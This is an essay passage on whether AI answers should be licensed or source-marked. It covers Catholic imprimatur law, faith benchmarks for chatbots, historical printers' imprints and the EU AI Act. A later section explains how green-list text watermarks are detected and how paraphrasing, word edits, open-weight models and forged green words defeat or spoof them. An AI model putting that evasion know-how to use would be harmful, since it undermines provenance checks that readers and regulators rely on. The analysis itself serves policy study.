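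Whether AI output counts as speech matters most for prior approval. If it does, a government licensing requirement for answers would face the heavy presumption against prior restraints, though people could still sue for defamation, as they can sue newspapers. If it does not, the Constitution would place few limits on licensing.

### Competition, general law and the trouble with accuracy

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, makes an economic version of Milton's case for open contest. Chatbots compete with one another and with search engines, newspapers and other sources. Zhang thinks enough competition of both kinds can reduce harmful content, bias and misinformation. He considers licences unnecessary and thinks they may damage this competition. He also doubts that regulators could agree on what to forbid. China's 2023 rules, for example, require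 AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image.

Zhang accepts regulation for privacy and copyright because the market cannot repair every harm. A rival's better answer, for example, cannot undo the disclosure of someone's medical history. He favours transparency, traceability and audits. When someone sues, he would have courts look for tangible harm and then apply a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution costing B when B < P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Zhang prefers the marginal version, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If an extra check costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 loss from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, it saves $2,500 in expected harm, so the company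 should have made it.

Competition corrects errors better when the competitors make different ones. If three chatbots each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on average on one question in a thousand. If they learned their mistakes from the same web pages, all three could be wrong on nearly one question in ten, and a user who compared their answers would become more confident in a false one.

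Dickinson relies on general law, while Zhang relies on competition. His examples include the comic book industry, which adopted a strict code of self-censorship after Senate hearings in 1954. The code was formally voluntary, but publishers accepted it to avoid government regulation. He also notes that American courts applied ordinary negligence law to early elevators before legislatures added detailed rules. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look silly now, but elevators are an awkward example for him because passengers cannot inspect a brake, and some of the same statutes required safety devices.

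Dickinson argues that existing defamation law covers false statements by chatbots, such as ChatGPT's claim that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. The results so far are mixed. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck. Public figures in the United States must prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard to show when a machine composed it. Starbuck's theory is that the chatbot's own output is evidence of Google's fault.

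Milton's complaint that licensers pass only received opinion also has a modern version. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe an "accuracy paradox" in European regulation, which treats accuracy as the main cure for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. In practice, accuracy means agreement with a reference set of facts that somebody has chosen. A model tuned to match that set may present a disputed question as settled, and users who find the model usually right stop checking. Li, Yi and Chen still want models to be accurate, but they ask regulators to also require that models express uncertainty and leave room for differing views. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much an accuracy rule narrows a model's answers.

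### When correction comes too late

Competition and lawsuits both work after somebody has received a wrong answer. That is tolerable when money can repair the harm, as in the case Li and colleagues mention of an Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot wrongly told he could claim a discount after flying. But competition comes too late for a patient who has taken the wrong dose of a drug. Dickinson's own history includes this objection. He explains that the English Crown turned to licensing partly because a seditious pamphlet had already spread by the time officials found its printer.

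Readers also seek a second opinion only if they suspect an error. A fluent, confident answer gives them little reason to suspect one, and a lay person may be unable to tell which of two medical answers is better. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that courts should hold the companies responsible. The prospect of damages would give a company reason to check its product beforehand, though a small or careless company might take the risk.

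Two of Milton's own remarks strengthen the reply. He thought religious books seldom misled uneducated readers unless a clergyman explained and recommended them, but a chatbot can do the explaining itself. He also defended open publication but feared house-to-house persuasion, which a chatbot resembles more closely because it answers one person in private, where critics may never see the answer.

This suggests that the case against prior approval is weaker for questions about drug doses or a child in distress, where harm comes fast and competent people largely agree on the answer. It doesn't prove that a licenser would catch the error. The reply also has much less force on disputed questions of religion and politics, where an examiner would have little except accepted opinion to go by.

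## The case for an authority that vouches for answers

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion every week, nearly half about Islam and just over a third about Christianity, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). The polling firm Barna found that 48 percent of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, as reported in Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026). But 83 percent of practising Christians and 94 percent of Protestant pastors were concerned that AI could misinterpret scripture, according to Barna research covered in Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* (2026).

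Someone who asks a chatbot what the Catholic Church teaches about organ donation is no better able to spot an error than a patient with a medical question. People normally deal with this by relying on someone else's check. For example, they trust the body that examined and registered their pharmacist. One competent examination can serve thousands of people who could not have conducted it themselves.

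For a believer, errors that endanger the soul are among those no court can compensate. A secular government need not share that belief to see why a church that holds it wants to examine what people teach in its name.

A religious community also has a special claim over its own teaching. A modern state should not rule on whether God is three persons, but whether the Catholic Church teaches this is a question of fact, and the Church is best placed to answer it. A company that attributes to the Church a doctrine it does not hold misrepresents the Church, as a newspaper does when it invents a quotation. An authority can correct this by vouching for some answers without stopping anyone from publishing others. Its examiners need to know only what one church teaches, not the whole truth that Milton said no licenser possesses.

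### How the Church kept approval after dropping the ban

When the Index lost its legal force in 1966, Rome said that the penalties had ended but that pastors still had a duty to protect faith and morals from harmful writings, according to the *Catholic Herald*. *Ecclesiae Pastorum* (March 1975), a decree from the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, set new rules for carrying out that duty. Leo X had required approval for every book, but the decree required it mainly for texts that Catholics pray from, teach from or find on sale in a church.

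The Church's present law, in canons 822 to 832 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* of 1983, follows the decree closely. There are small differences. The decree let a local bishop approve an edition of the Bible, for example, while the Code reserves this to the Holy See (the pope and his offices) or the national conference of bishops. The main rules are these:

| Kind of writing | What the Code requires | Canon |
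|---|---|---|
| Bibles and their translations | Approval by the Holy See or the bishops' conference; translations also need explanatory notes | 825 |
| Prayer books | The local bishop's permission | 826 |
| Catechisms and other texts for religious instruction | The local bishop's approval | 827 |
| Textbooks on scripture, theology, canon law, church history, religion or morals | Approval, before or after publication, if schools are to base their teaching on them | 827 |
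| Other books on the same subjects | Approval recommended, not required | 827 |
| Anything on religion or morals sold or displayed in a church | Permission or later approval | 827 |
| Writings on religion or morals by members of religious orders | Their superior's permission | 832 |

National catechisms also need the Holy See's approval. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Response to the proposed doubts* (1980) confirmed that the 1975 decree had not ended this requirement.

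Censors work much as they did after 1907, but a bishop who refuses permission must now always tell the author why. In 1992 the same Congregation added details in *Some Aspects of the Use of the Instruments of Social Communication*. An author who asks for permission has a right to an answer and may appeal a refusal to Rome. The author may also apply to a second bishop, such as the one where the publisher works, but must disclose the first refusal. The second bishop must ask the first for his reasons. A book cannot carry only the words "with ecclesiastical approval" and should print the bishop's name and the date and place of his decision.

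These rules address some of the old complaints about licensing. Authors now learn the reasons for a decision and can contest them, whereas the old Index gave none. Readers also know which bishop to hold responsible.

IntraText's *Canon 661*, from the separate code for the Eastern Catholic churches, distinguishes three strengths of endorsement. The word *imprimatur* alone means the work is free from doctrinal error. Approval means the Church accepts the text or the text agrees with authentic doctrine. Praise or a blessing from a bishop means the work expresses the doctrine well and he recommends it. Few proposals for certifying AI define a seal's meaning so precisely, though readers may not notice such distinctions.

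The system is partly compulsory. Canon 823 lets bishops demand to see any writing by a Catholic that touches on faith or morals, and condemn works they judge harmful. Under the 1992 instruction, a bishop may impose this demand on one person or a whole category, such as clergy or Catholic publishing houses, and may apply Church penalties. But he has no such power over anyone outside the Church, and civil authorities no longer seize books for him.

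### Whether the rules reach websites and chatbots

The Code predates the web, but canon 824 extends the rules on books to "any writings whatsoever which are destined for public distribution", unless the contrary is evident. On a plain reading, a catechism published on a website needs a bishop's approval just as a printed one does.

In practice, Church authorities have asked for less online. The *Protocol for Catholic Media Programming and Media Outlets* (2000), issued by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, encourages websites and broadcasters that present Catholic teaching to apply voluntarily to the local bishop. Without his approval, they may not claim that their programming is "Catholic". Those that want to operate as Catholic outlets submit their aims, editorial standards, usual sources and the names of the people in charge. Approval lasts five years, and the bishop can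 revoke it at any time and announce that he has done so. For national broadcasters, a committee also examines a sample of programmes and checks that the outlet has a way of handling complaints. The protocol acknowledges that the conference could not possibly oversee every website, since people can read a site anywhere in the world.

A bishop's approval of a radio station is a closer precedent for AI than the imprimatur is, because he approves a producer whose future output he has not seen, relying on its methods, its staff and his power to withdraw approval. A sample of output is better evidence about a radio station than about a chatbot, whose answers vary with each user's wording, but the five-year limit on approval and the duty to reapply after a change of policy or management would suit AI well. A developer may change its model several times a year, and each update could require a new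 application.

In *The Church and Internet* (2002), the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, then the Vatican's media office, found it confusing that sites calling themselves Catholic mixed eccentric interpretations with official positions. It suggested that voluntary certification "might be helpful" for doctrinal material, and said that the aim was to guide users, not to censor anyone. National Catholic Register's *Do Blogs Need Imprimaturs?* describes how some Catholic bloggers wanted a kind of imprimatur to show that their writing reflected the faith, while others were happy to be left alone. When the bishops' synod, an assembly that advises the pope, later raised certification again, a writer on the religion site Patheos called it unfeasible, arguing that the Church could hardly be expected to supervise every personal website, even those that would welcome it.

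Chatbots fit the canons even less well. A bishop might say that a program explaining Catholic doctrine to the public gives catechetical instruction and so needs approval. Its owner could answer that each reply goes to one person and so is not written for public distribution. Canon 829 is a more serious obstacle, because approval covers only the original text, not new editions or translations. If approval of a catechism does not cover its French translation, it can hardly cover a chatbot's paraphrase.

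People also could not read the answers before users see them. Spending one minute on each question about religion that ChatGPT receives in a week would take about 29,000 full-time examiners. An authority that wants to vouch for a chatbot has to examine something more stable, such as its sources, its instructions or its performance on a test.

### Magisterium AI and the disputed answer on deacons

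Magisterium AI is a chatbot that answers questions from a library of Church documents. Its name is the Latin term for the Church's teaching authority. Matthew Harvey Sanders, a Canadian entrepreneur, launched it in 2023 through his company, Longbeard. Chatbots of this kind usually search their library for passages relevant to the question, add them to the model's input, and have the model write an answer that cites them.

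Some Catholics want the Church to stay away from such tools. Sanders replies that a ban would only push people towards private accounts that nobody in the Church can see or influence. In an interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), he compared AI to the printing press as a means of spreading the faith. He also warned the Church against depending on systems it does not control, because "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say". The warning also applies to Longbeard, a private company that decides which documents its chatbot uses.

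Sanders wants the Vatican to help build an authoritative Catholic benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule to measure how faithfully AI models present Church teaching. He suggests drawing on Catholic scholars and universities around the world. He has a commercial interest in the idea, because a specialist Catholic chatbot would probably do well on such a test. The interview appeared in Crux, a Catholic news site, which discloses that Longbeard has sponsored it for many years.

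Sanders has in mind the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Pope Leo XIV approved in May 2026. It brings together four Vatican departments (doctrine, human development, culture and education, and communication) and the papal academies for life, sciences and social sciences. It will share information among them and draft policy on the use of AI. According to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*, members first met on 17 June and broadly agreed to coordinate the use of AI inside the Vatican and to offer guidance and support to the many AI projects outside it.

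The second task could lead to a benchmark, but neither task amounts to certifying chatbots. In *Catholic AI* (Shiner, 2026), the commission's president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, was more concerned with accountability, workers and weapons than with certification. He also said that the Vatican's own use of AI needed norms and guidelines, and that technologies are "never neutral" because they bear the marks of their makers.

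A critic writing in the National Catholic Reporter, an independent American newspaper, asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The chatbot replied that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons". It also claimed that deacons represent Christ as head of the Church in the same way as priests and bishops, citing two articles from a conservative academic journal. According to the critic, the Church describes deacons as acting in the person of Christ the servant, and the question of ordaining women as deacons remains open.

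One question is a small test, and the critic plainly had views on the subject. The critic also found that the chatbot gave straightforward Catholic teaching on COVID-19 vaccines and homosexuality. But the error on deacons was serious, because the chatbot presented some theologians' opinion as the Church's settled teaching. Catholic law tries to prevent the same mistake by telling human censors to set aside the views of their own school of thought. Approving the library would not have solved the problem if it contained both official documents and journal articles and the model did not distinguish between them.

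A Catholic benchmark could catch this kind of mistake if the right answer to some of its questions were "the Church has not settled this." But its writers would have to agree on which questions are open. Catholics who disagree about women deacons also tend to disagree about whether the matter is closed, so the claim that a church knows its own teaching is weaker on the questions where people most want guidance.

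An essay in Public Discourse argues that citations to Church documents give a chatbot's answers "seeming legitimacy", and that the name Magisterium AI adds to the confusion. Because people readily trust automated answers and find it easier to consult a phone than to make an appointment with a priest, the author thinks authority may pass from the Church to a machine that cannot have faith or care about the person asking. When the author asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers, it replied that it could. But even a chatbot that never made a mistake would trouble the author, because people learn moral judgment by practising it and not by collecting answers.

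A bishop's approval would help with the first part of this objection, that a citation lends the chatbot authority nobody has granted it, because a named bishop could state openly what he had examined and take responsibility for it. But his approval might also make people more willing to let a chatbot settle their moral questions, which the author fears more than the occasional false citation.

### Scoring models against a faith

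Evangelical Protestants have already built benchmarks of the kind that Sanders wants from the Vatican. The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches, published the first edition of its *AI Christian Benchmark* in 2025. Seven scholars graded seven models' answers to seven common questions about Christianity. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered that Christians regard the resurrection as foundational and take it as fact. A model from Meta answered that there was limited empirical evidence from a historical standpoint. A secular historian might well prefer Meta's answer.

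The 2026 edition tested 46 models on theology, ethics, knowledge of the Bible and behaviour that encourages emotional attachment. The French version, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), reports that the models did very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than people did. The researchers also asked ethics questions based on the Ten Commandments, with and without a reference to Christianity. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully consents, and whether it is wrong *in Christianity*. The models averaged 2.3 out of 5 on the plain questions and 3.9 on those that mentioned Christianity.

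The models therefore held a good deal of information about Christian ethics that they left out unless prompted for it. But the first version of the question is about what is right, and a model that gives several views has not necessarily made an error. The second is about what a particular religion teaches, and a religious authority can reasonably grade answers to that. For this purpose 3.9 is the better measure, and it leaves room for improvement, at least in the eyes of evangelical scholars. A seal on the model would have to state which kind of question it covered.

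Graham and Noble do not expect secular companies to teach Christianity by default. They favour "principled pluralism", under which a model would let each tradition present its own core beliefs accurately and in depth. They also suggest giving models "skill" files, written instructions that a model can load as needed. A church could examine such a file as it examines a book, because the text is fixed. The church's approval would cover the instructions, but not every answer a model produced from them.

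Other religious benchmarks come from companies that have products to sell. When Gloo, which makes technology for churches, announced a Christian benchmark, it also announced that its own models beat others by more than 30 points on the part that measures faith. TrueCatholic's *How faithful is your AI to Catholic teaching?* (2026) tested five leading models and the company's own product on 50 questions. The best of the five got a C+, but all five ran without special instructions, while TrueCatholic's product used instructions the company had written for it. TrueCatholic also marked the leading models down for returning to neutral answers when a user asked for an "honest, unbiased opinion", though some users would count those answers as a success. A company can publish a useful test, but it should not be the only one to certify its own product.

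Researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, universities with Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish roots, launched a broader academic project in May 2026, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that they tested 27 models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. They also collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 American adults on whether people expected religion to appear in answers to personal and ethical questions. They concluded that a model should recognize when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. No church could set that standard alone, because it depends on what users of every faith and none expect.

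### Publishers who vouch for human authorship

Some Catholic publishers would rather vouch for their writers than for AI. In October 2026 the website Catholic Culture published the *Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text (PAACCT)*, which invites Catholic institutions, writers, editors and artists to renounce certain uses of AI and to be honest about any others. The pledge includes detailed conditions and a public list of signatories. Its preamble quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says that AI systems lack a moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences".

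That quotation shows why the signatories care who wrote a text as well as whether it is correct. They think a Catholic writer who explains the faith is answerable for the explanation, and that a language model cannot be. The pledge needs no censor and leaves everyone else free to use AI. But readers have to trust the signatories to keep it, and a human author can still get doctrine wrong, so in that respect the pledge is more like a publisher's imprint than an imprimatur.

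### Requiring AI to justify itself first

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two legal scholars, make a secular case for prior approval in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that regulators have mostly acted after AI systems harmed people, many of whom had little chance of redress. They would make a high-risk system unlawful until its developer convinced a licensing agency that it was secure, accurate, free of unlawful discrimination, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

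Licensing mainly changes who has to prove what. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about combining drugs. In an ordinary lawsuit, the patient's family has to show that the company was at fault, often with evidence that only the company holds. Under a licence, the company would have to show, before any patient used the chatbot, how often it was wrong. Explaining how the system works would not be enough, because a hospital could explain exactly how its software ranks patients for treatment and still have no good reason for ranking them that way.

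This proposal is stricter in form than the Catholic Church's present rules. Canon law recommends but does not require approval for most religious books, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale would forbid a high-risk system until an agency permitted it, as Leo X did with books. But their rule would cover far fewer things, and an agency can measure a system's error rate on drug interactions without judging whether its opinions are orthodox. Accuracy would be harder to separate from orthodoxy if a government classed chatbots that discuss religion or elections as high-risk, because enforcing accuracy would then draw officials into disputes over doctrine and politics.

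Licensing would also favour companies that can afford it. Some leading AI developers have asked for licences, which Dickinson would probably take as a warning, since he argues that hasty rules protect established firms. Limiting the requirement to high-risk uses would reduce that advantage. Someone who built a chatbot about parish history would need no permission, but a start-up with a safer way to check drug doses would still have to pay to prove its method before it could sell anything.

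## The case for marking the source and leaving the content alone

Milton opposed examining books before publication but approved of an order that printers register their names. Many people who distrust official examiners take a similar position on AI. They would let anyone publish, with no authority ruling on what is true, but would require a mark showing where a text came from. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have all adopted some version of this requirement since 2024.

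### Why books had to name their makers

In April 1546 the Council of Trent complained that printers were issuing Bibles and commentaries from presses that were "ofttimes unnamed, often even fictitious" (Hanover Historical Texts Project translation). The council thought it worse still that these books left out the author's name. A single sentence of its decree forbade anyone to print an anonymous book on sacred matters or to sell or keep one that the bishop had not approved. The council therefore wanted names to help with approval, since a bishop who found an error needed to know whom to summon.

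England had similar rules. Henry VIII's *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* of 1530 required printers of English books on scripture to get the bishop's approval and to print the examiner's name beside their own. In July 1546, three months after the decree at Trent, another royal proclamation required every English book, ballad and play to carry the printer's name, the author's name and the date.

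In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, tried a different method. It ordered every press owner to register their press with the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, whose wardens could search the premises. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) lists the decree's provisions, none of which required a name on the book itself. The Stationers had lobbied for the decree. They told the queen's council that heresy and sedition would spread if any man could print, whereas "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". They also wanted to protect their monopolies on the most profitable books.

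The Star Chamber's decree of July 1637 combined licensing with marking the source. Under its eighth article, printed in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, every printed work, including ballads, charts and portraits, had to carry the names of its printer, its author and the person who had paid for the printing. Officials could seize works without these names, destroy the press and have the printer fined, imprisoned or whipped. The next article forbade anyone to forge the name or mark of the Stationers' Company or of an authorized printer. The licence also had to appear at the front, so a lawful English book of 1638 named its author, its printer and the person who had approved it.

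Authors' names had uses besides punishment. In his *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008), Deazley notes that when Parliament required them in January 1642, one purpose was to show that the author had agreed to publication. A reader could also use the name to decide how far to trust a book.

### Pierre Marteau of Cologne

A printer who wanted to avoid these rules could print a false name. From about 1660, French books appeared under the name of Pierre Marteau, or Peter Hammer, a fictitious printer in Cologne. King's College London's *The use of a fictitious imprint* credits the invention to Jan Elzevir, a printer in Leiden. Other printers quickly borrowed the name for books on religious disputes and politics, and for pornography.

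French law had required royal approval for new books since 1566, and the police could seize banned ones. A Cologne address put the supposed printer beyond their reach and concealed the real one, who might be working in Amsterdam or even Paris. Caroline Ball's *Item of the month* (2024), an article for Durham University's library, describes a Marteau book of 1689 about English politics. Someone had pasted in a bookseller's notice of a reward of 5,000 louis d'or, a large sum in gold, for identifying the author and publisher, so the imprint had evidently kept the publisher hidden.

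Printers extended the joke by crediting books to other invented publishers, including Marteau's widow, his son, and a colleague named Adrien l'Enclume, or Adrian the Anvil. One book's imprint was the house of Henry Herring, in the middle of the sea. The German firm Brockhaus was still using "Peter Hammer in Köln" in the nineteenth century for works likely to annoy the Prussian censor.

Hardly anyone in the trade believed the address was real. According to Rare Book Monthly's *Books in Weird Places* (2020), printing a book under Marteau's name was a sure way to attract readers who wanted uncensored books. Readers could therefore correctly infer from the false imprint that the authorities would dislike the contents, but the police learned much less from it. The naming rule worked best on printers with a shop and a reputation to lose, whom the police could probably have found anyway.

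### Accountability without a ruling on truth

Officials of the time used names to enforce doctrine, but a rule requiring names doesn't need a doctrine behind it. An official checking an imprint only has to establish who made the work, which takes no training in theology or medicine. People who are harmed then know whom to sue, critics know whom to answer, and readers can decide whether to trust the source. In Britain, campaign leaflets must name their printer and promoter, and since 2023 many online political adverts have had to name their promoter too, but nobody approves the content of either.

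Marking also takes little work. No staff of examiners could read all of a chatbot's answers, but software can mark each one as the chatbot produces it.

A source mark offers little to the person in the chat. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose already knows the answer came from a chatbot, and a mark would not show that the dose was wrong. The mark becomes useful when someone copies the text into, for example, a parish newsletter, a student essay or a product review, where later readers don't know its origin.

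### Names that exposed dissenters

The oldest objection to naming rules is that a government can use them to find its critics. Early on 8 October 1663, the royal press surveyor Roger L'Estrange raided the London workshop of the printer John Twyn, where an anonymous tract had been set in type. The tract, whose author is still unknown, argued that the people had a duty to execute a king who had shed innocent blood. Twyn said he did not know who had written it, and added that "it was not his Principle to betray the Authour". According to Keymer and Qiao's *John Twyn* (2024), he might have saved himself, or at least escaped the worst of his sentence, by giving a name. He never did, and the authorities hanged him in February 1664 and set his head on the city gate at Ludgate.

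The government had some reason for alarm, since prosecutors believed the tract was meant to support an uprising in the north of England that month. But the rule that would have identified its author applied equally to people who wrote against bishops, taxes or monopolies.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this history in *Talley v. California* (1960), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance requiring every handbill to carry the name and address of whoever had made and distributed it. Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of shops whose suppliers would not offer equal employment to Black, Mexican and Asian workers, and the city fined him ten dollars. Justice Hugo Black, for the majority, recalled that English courts had sentenced two Puritan ministers, John Penry and John Udal, to death over anonymous books. He wrote that persecuted groups had often been able to criticize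 their oppressors only anonymously.

Justice Tom Clark, who dissented with two colleagues, made the case for the imprint. He supported Talley's right of free speech "but not his freedom of anonymity". He reasoned that a man who speaks from a platform shows his face, and that the city was asking no more of a man who hands out leaflets. He saw no evidence that Talley would suffer for giving his name, and pointed out that 36 states banned anonymous election literature. The Court weakened that last point in 1995, when it struck down Ohio's ban.

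The majority left room for a narrower rule aimed at fraud or libel. English law had earlier tried a different compromise in section VI of the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, which required a printer to put his own name on everything he printed but to declare the author's only if the licenser asked. Readers knew which business was responsible, while the author could remain anonymous to them but not to the state.

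Similarly, a mark on AI output can identify the system that generated a text without identifying the person who typed the question. The company answers for its product, and the user keeps the anonymity that Talley wanted. The user stays anonymous only as long as the company has no record connecting answers to accounts, or withholds that record from the police. A developer could also give each user a separate hidden mark, which would identify the user.

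### How a text watermark works

An imprint is easy to omit when somebody copies a passage, but a watermark is in the choice of words, so it is copied with them. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known watermarking method in 2023. It makes the model favor words on a "green list".

Treating tokens as whole words keeps the arithmetic simple. Before drawing each word, the software feeds the previous word and a secret key into a function that sorts the whole vocabulary into green words and red words. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it exactly. The software then slightly raises the chances of the green words and draws as usual. Because the lists change with the preceding word, no word is always green and a reader sees nothing strange.

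Suppose the model gives "large" and "big" equal probability, and only "big" is green. A typical watermark setting multiplies the odds of green words by about seven, so the model writes "big" 88 percent of the time instead of 50. But if the model has just written "the Council of" in a passage about 1546 and gives "Trent" a probability of 99.9 percent, it will still write "Trent" more than 99 times in 100, even if that word is red. Creeds, quotations, dates and prayers that the model has memorized therefore carry very little watermark.

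The detector does not need the model. It takes the text and the key, rebuilds the list for each position, and counts how many words are green. If *g* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of words and *s* the number of green hits, then a text written without the key should contain about *gT* hits. The detector measures how far the real count exceeds this:

z = (s − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

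The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. So *z* is how many standard deviations the count is above what we'd expect by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked 200-word answer would have 100 green words on average. An answer with 130 green words exceeds that by 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, so *z* is about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high less than one time in 50,000.

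A 40-word answer with the same proportion of green words has 26 hits, against 20 expected. The standard deviation is 3.16, so *z* is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score as high by luck. To match the evidence in the longer answer, 34 of the 40 words would have to be green. For a given proportion of green words, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long scores twice as high. Many chatbot replies are short, which makes them harder to identify.

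Whoever runs the detector must also choose a threshold. A school that accused every student whose essay scored above 2 would wrongly accuse about 23 of every thousand honest students. With a threshold of 4, it would wrongly accuse about three in every hundred thousand, but it would miss most short texts and many edited ones. The formula also treats every word as a separate trial. A litany with one response repeated forty times contains the same pairs of words over and over and could score high by accident, so a well-designed detector counts each pair once.

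### What ordinary editing does to it

Suppose an editor replaces 60 randomly chosen words in the 200-word answer. The new words are green only half the time. Each change also alters the list for the next word, so only about 98 of the original word pairs remain. The expected number of hits falls from 130 to about 115, and *z* falls from 4.2 to about 2.1. The editor has kept 70 percent of the machine's words, but the score is no longer strong evidence that a machine wrote any of them.

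Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 broadly fit this arithmetic, although newer methods hold up better than the simple one. In *MarkTune* (2025), deleting words or swapping in synonyms at random weakened the mark but also damaged the text. Paraphrasing kept the text readable while making most watermarks harder to find, and people paraphrase for innocent reasons. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), detection was close to perfect on untouched text and still good after one paraphrase or a translation into French and back, but worse after three rounds of paraphrasing. After a model summarized a text and expanded the summary to full length again, one type of watermark became hard to tell from chance.

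Better detectors recover part of the loss. *TTMark* (2026) uses pairs of words as an additional signal, which improved detection of all three watermarks tested, including Google's SynthID-Text, after researchers edited 30 percent of each passage. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports a method that detects marked text well after translation into German and French, though detection still declined as more words changed. After paraphrasing, the best method at the strictest threshold depended on whether the researchers compared marked text with human writing or with unmarked AI text, so a regulator that set a pass mark would have to specify the comparison. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extends the green-list detector to models that do not write strictly from left to right, and finds about the same resistance to random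 edits.

In most of these experiments, researchers tested their own watermarks, so they knew which one to look for. Outside the laboratory, someone with a suspicious text may not know which company's key to try.

A larger gap is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark, because the software that picks the words usually adds the watermark. *MarkTune* puts the watermark into the model's parameters instead and tests whether it survives further training. Even so, a watermark rule will mostly reach companies that run their own models and wish to obey the law. People who want to hide a text's source, as publishers did with the false imprint Pierre Marteau, could use a downloaded model.

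Watermarks can also be forged, a problem the Star Chamber faced when it banned forged marks. Someone who learned enough of a company's green list could write a libel, fill it with green words and make it appear to come from that company's chatbot. A watermark is therefore decent evidence in an inquiry but poor proof on its own.

### Signed metadata

The other main form of provenance label is signed metadata, which is attached to a file rather than embedded in its words or pixels. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its labels are known publicly as Content Credentials.

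A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a short record of what it did, such as which model generated the picture and on what day. It then computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. The tool adds the hash to the record and signs it all with a private cryptographic key. A certificate from a body that the checking software trusts identifies the key's owner. To check a picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and tests the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file or the record since the signing. If an editor crops the picture with a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed entry, and the viewer can see the history.

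| | Watermark in text | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mark is | In the choice of words | In a record attached to the file |
| Evidence it gives | A probability, stronger for long texts | A signature that matches or fails |
| What it can record | Usually only that one system wrote the text | Tool, date, edits and sometimes a person's name |
| What removes it | Heavy rewriting | Copying the text, taking a screenshot, or uploading to a site that strips metadata |
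| How to forge it | Learn the green list | Steal a key or deceive the issuer of certificates |

Content Credentials suit photographs and official documents, where an honest publisher wants to prove that a file is its own, but they work poorly for chatbot answers because the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A missing credential proves nothing, since most files have never had one. A valid credential, like an imprint, establishes only who is answerable for the content, not whether it is true. For example, a genuine camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

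### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the rule on machine-readable marks, has applied since 2 August 2026. It also requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must label it clearly. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* attributes the later December date for marking older systems to an amending law, the AI Omnibus.

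Compliance Hub (2026) notes that the article does not state which technology counts as machine-readable or how robust a watermark must be. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill the gap. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, one part contains commitments for providers on marking and detection, and the other deals with labels for publishers. Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, and according to Reed Smith it has now formally been found adequate. A company that ignores the code will have to persuade regulators that its own method is good enough, and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if it fails.

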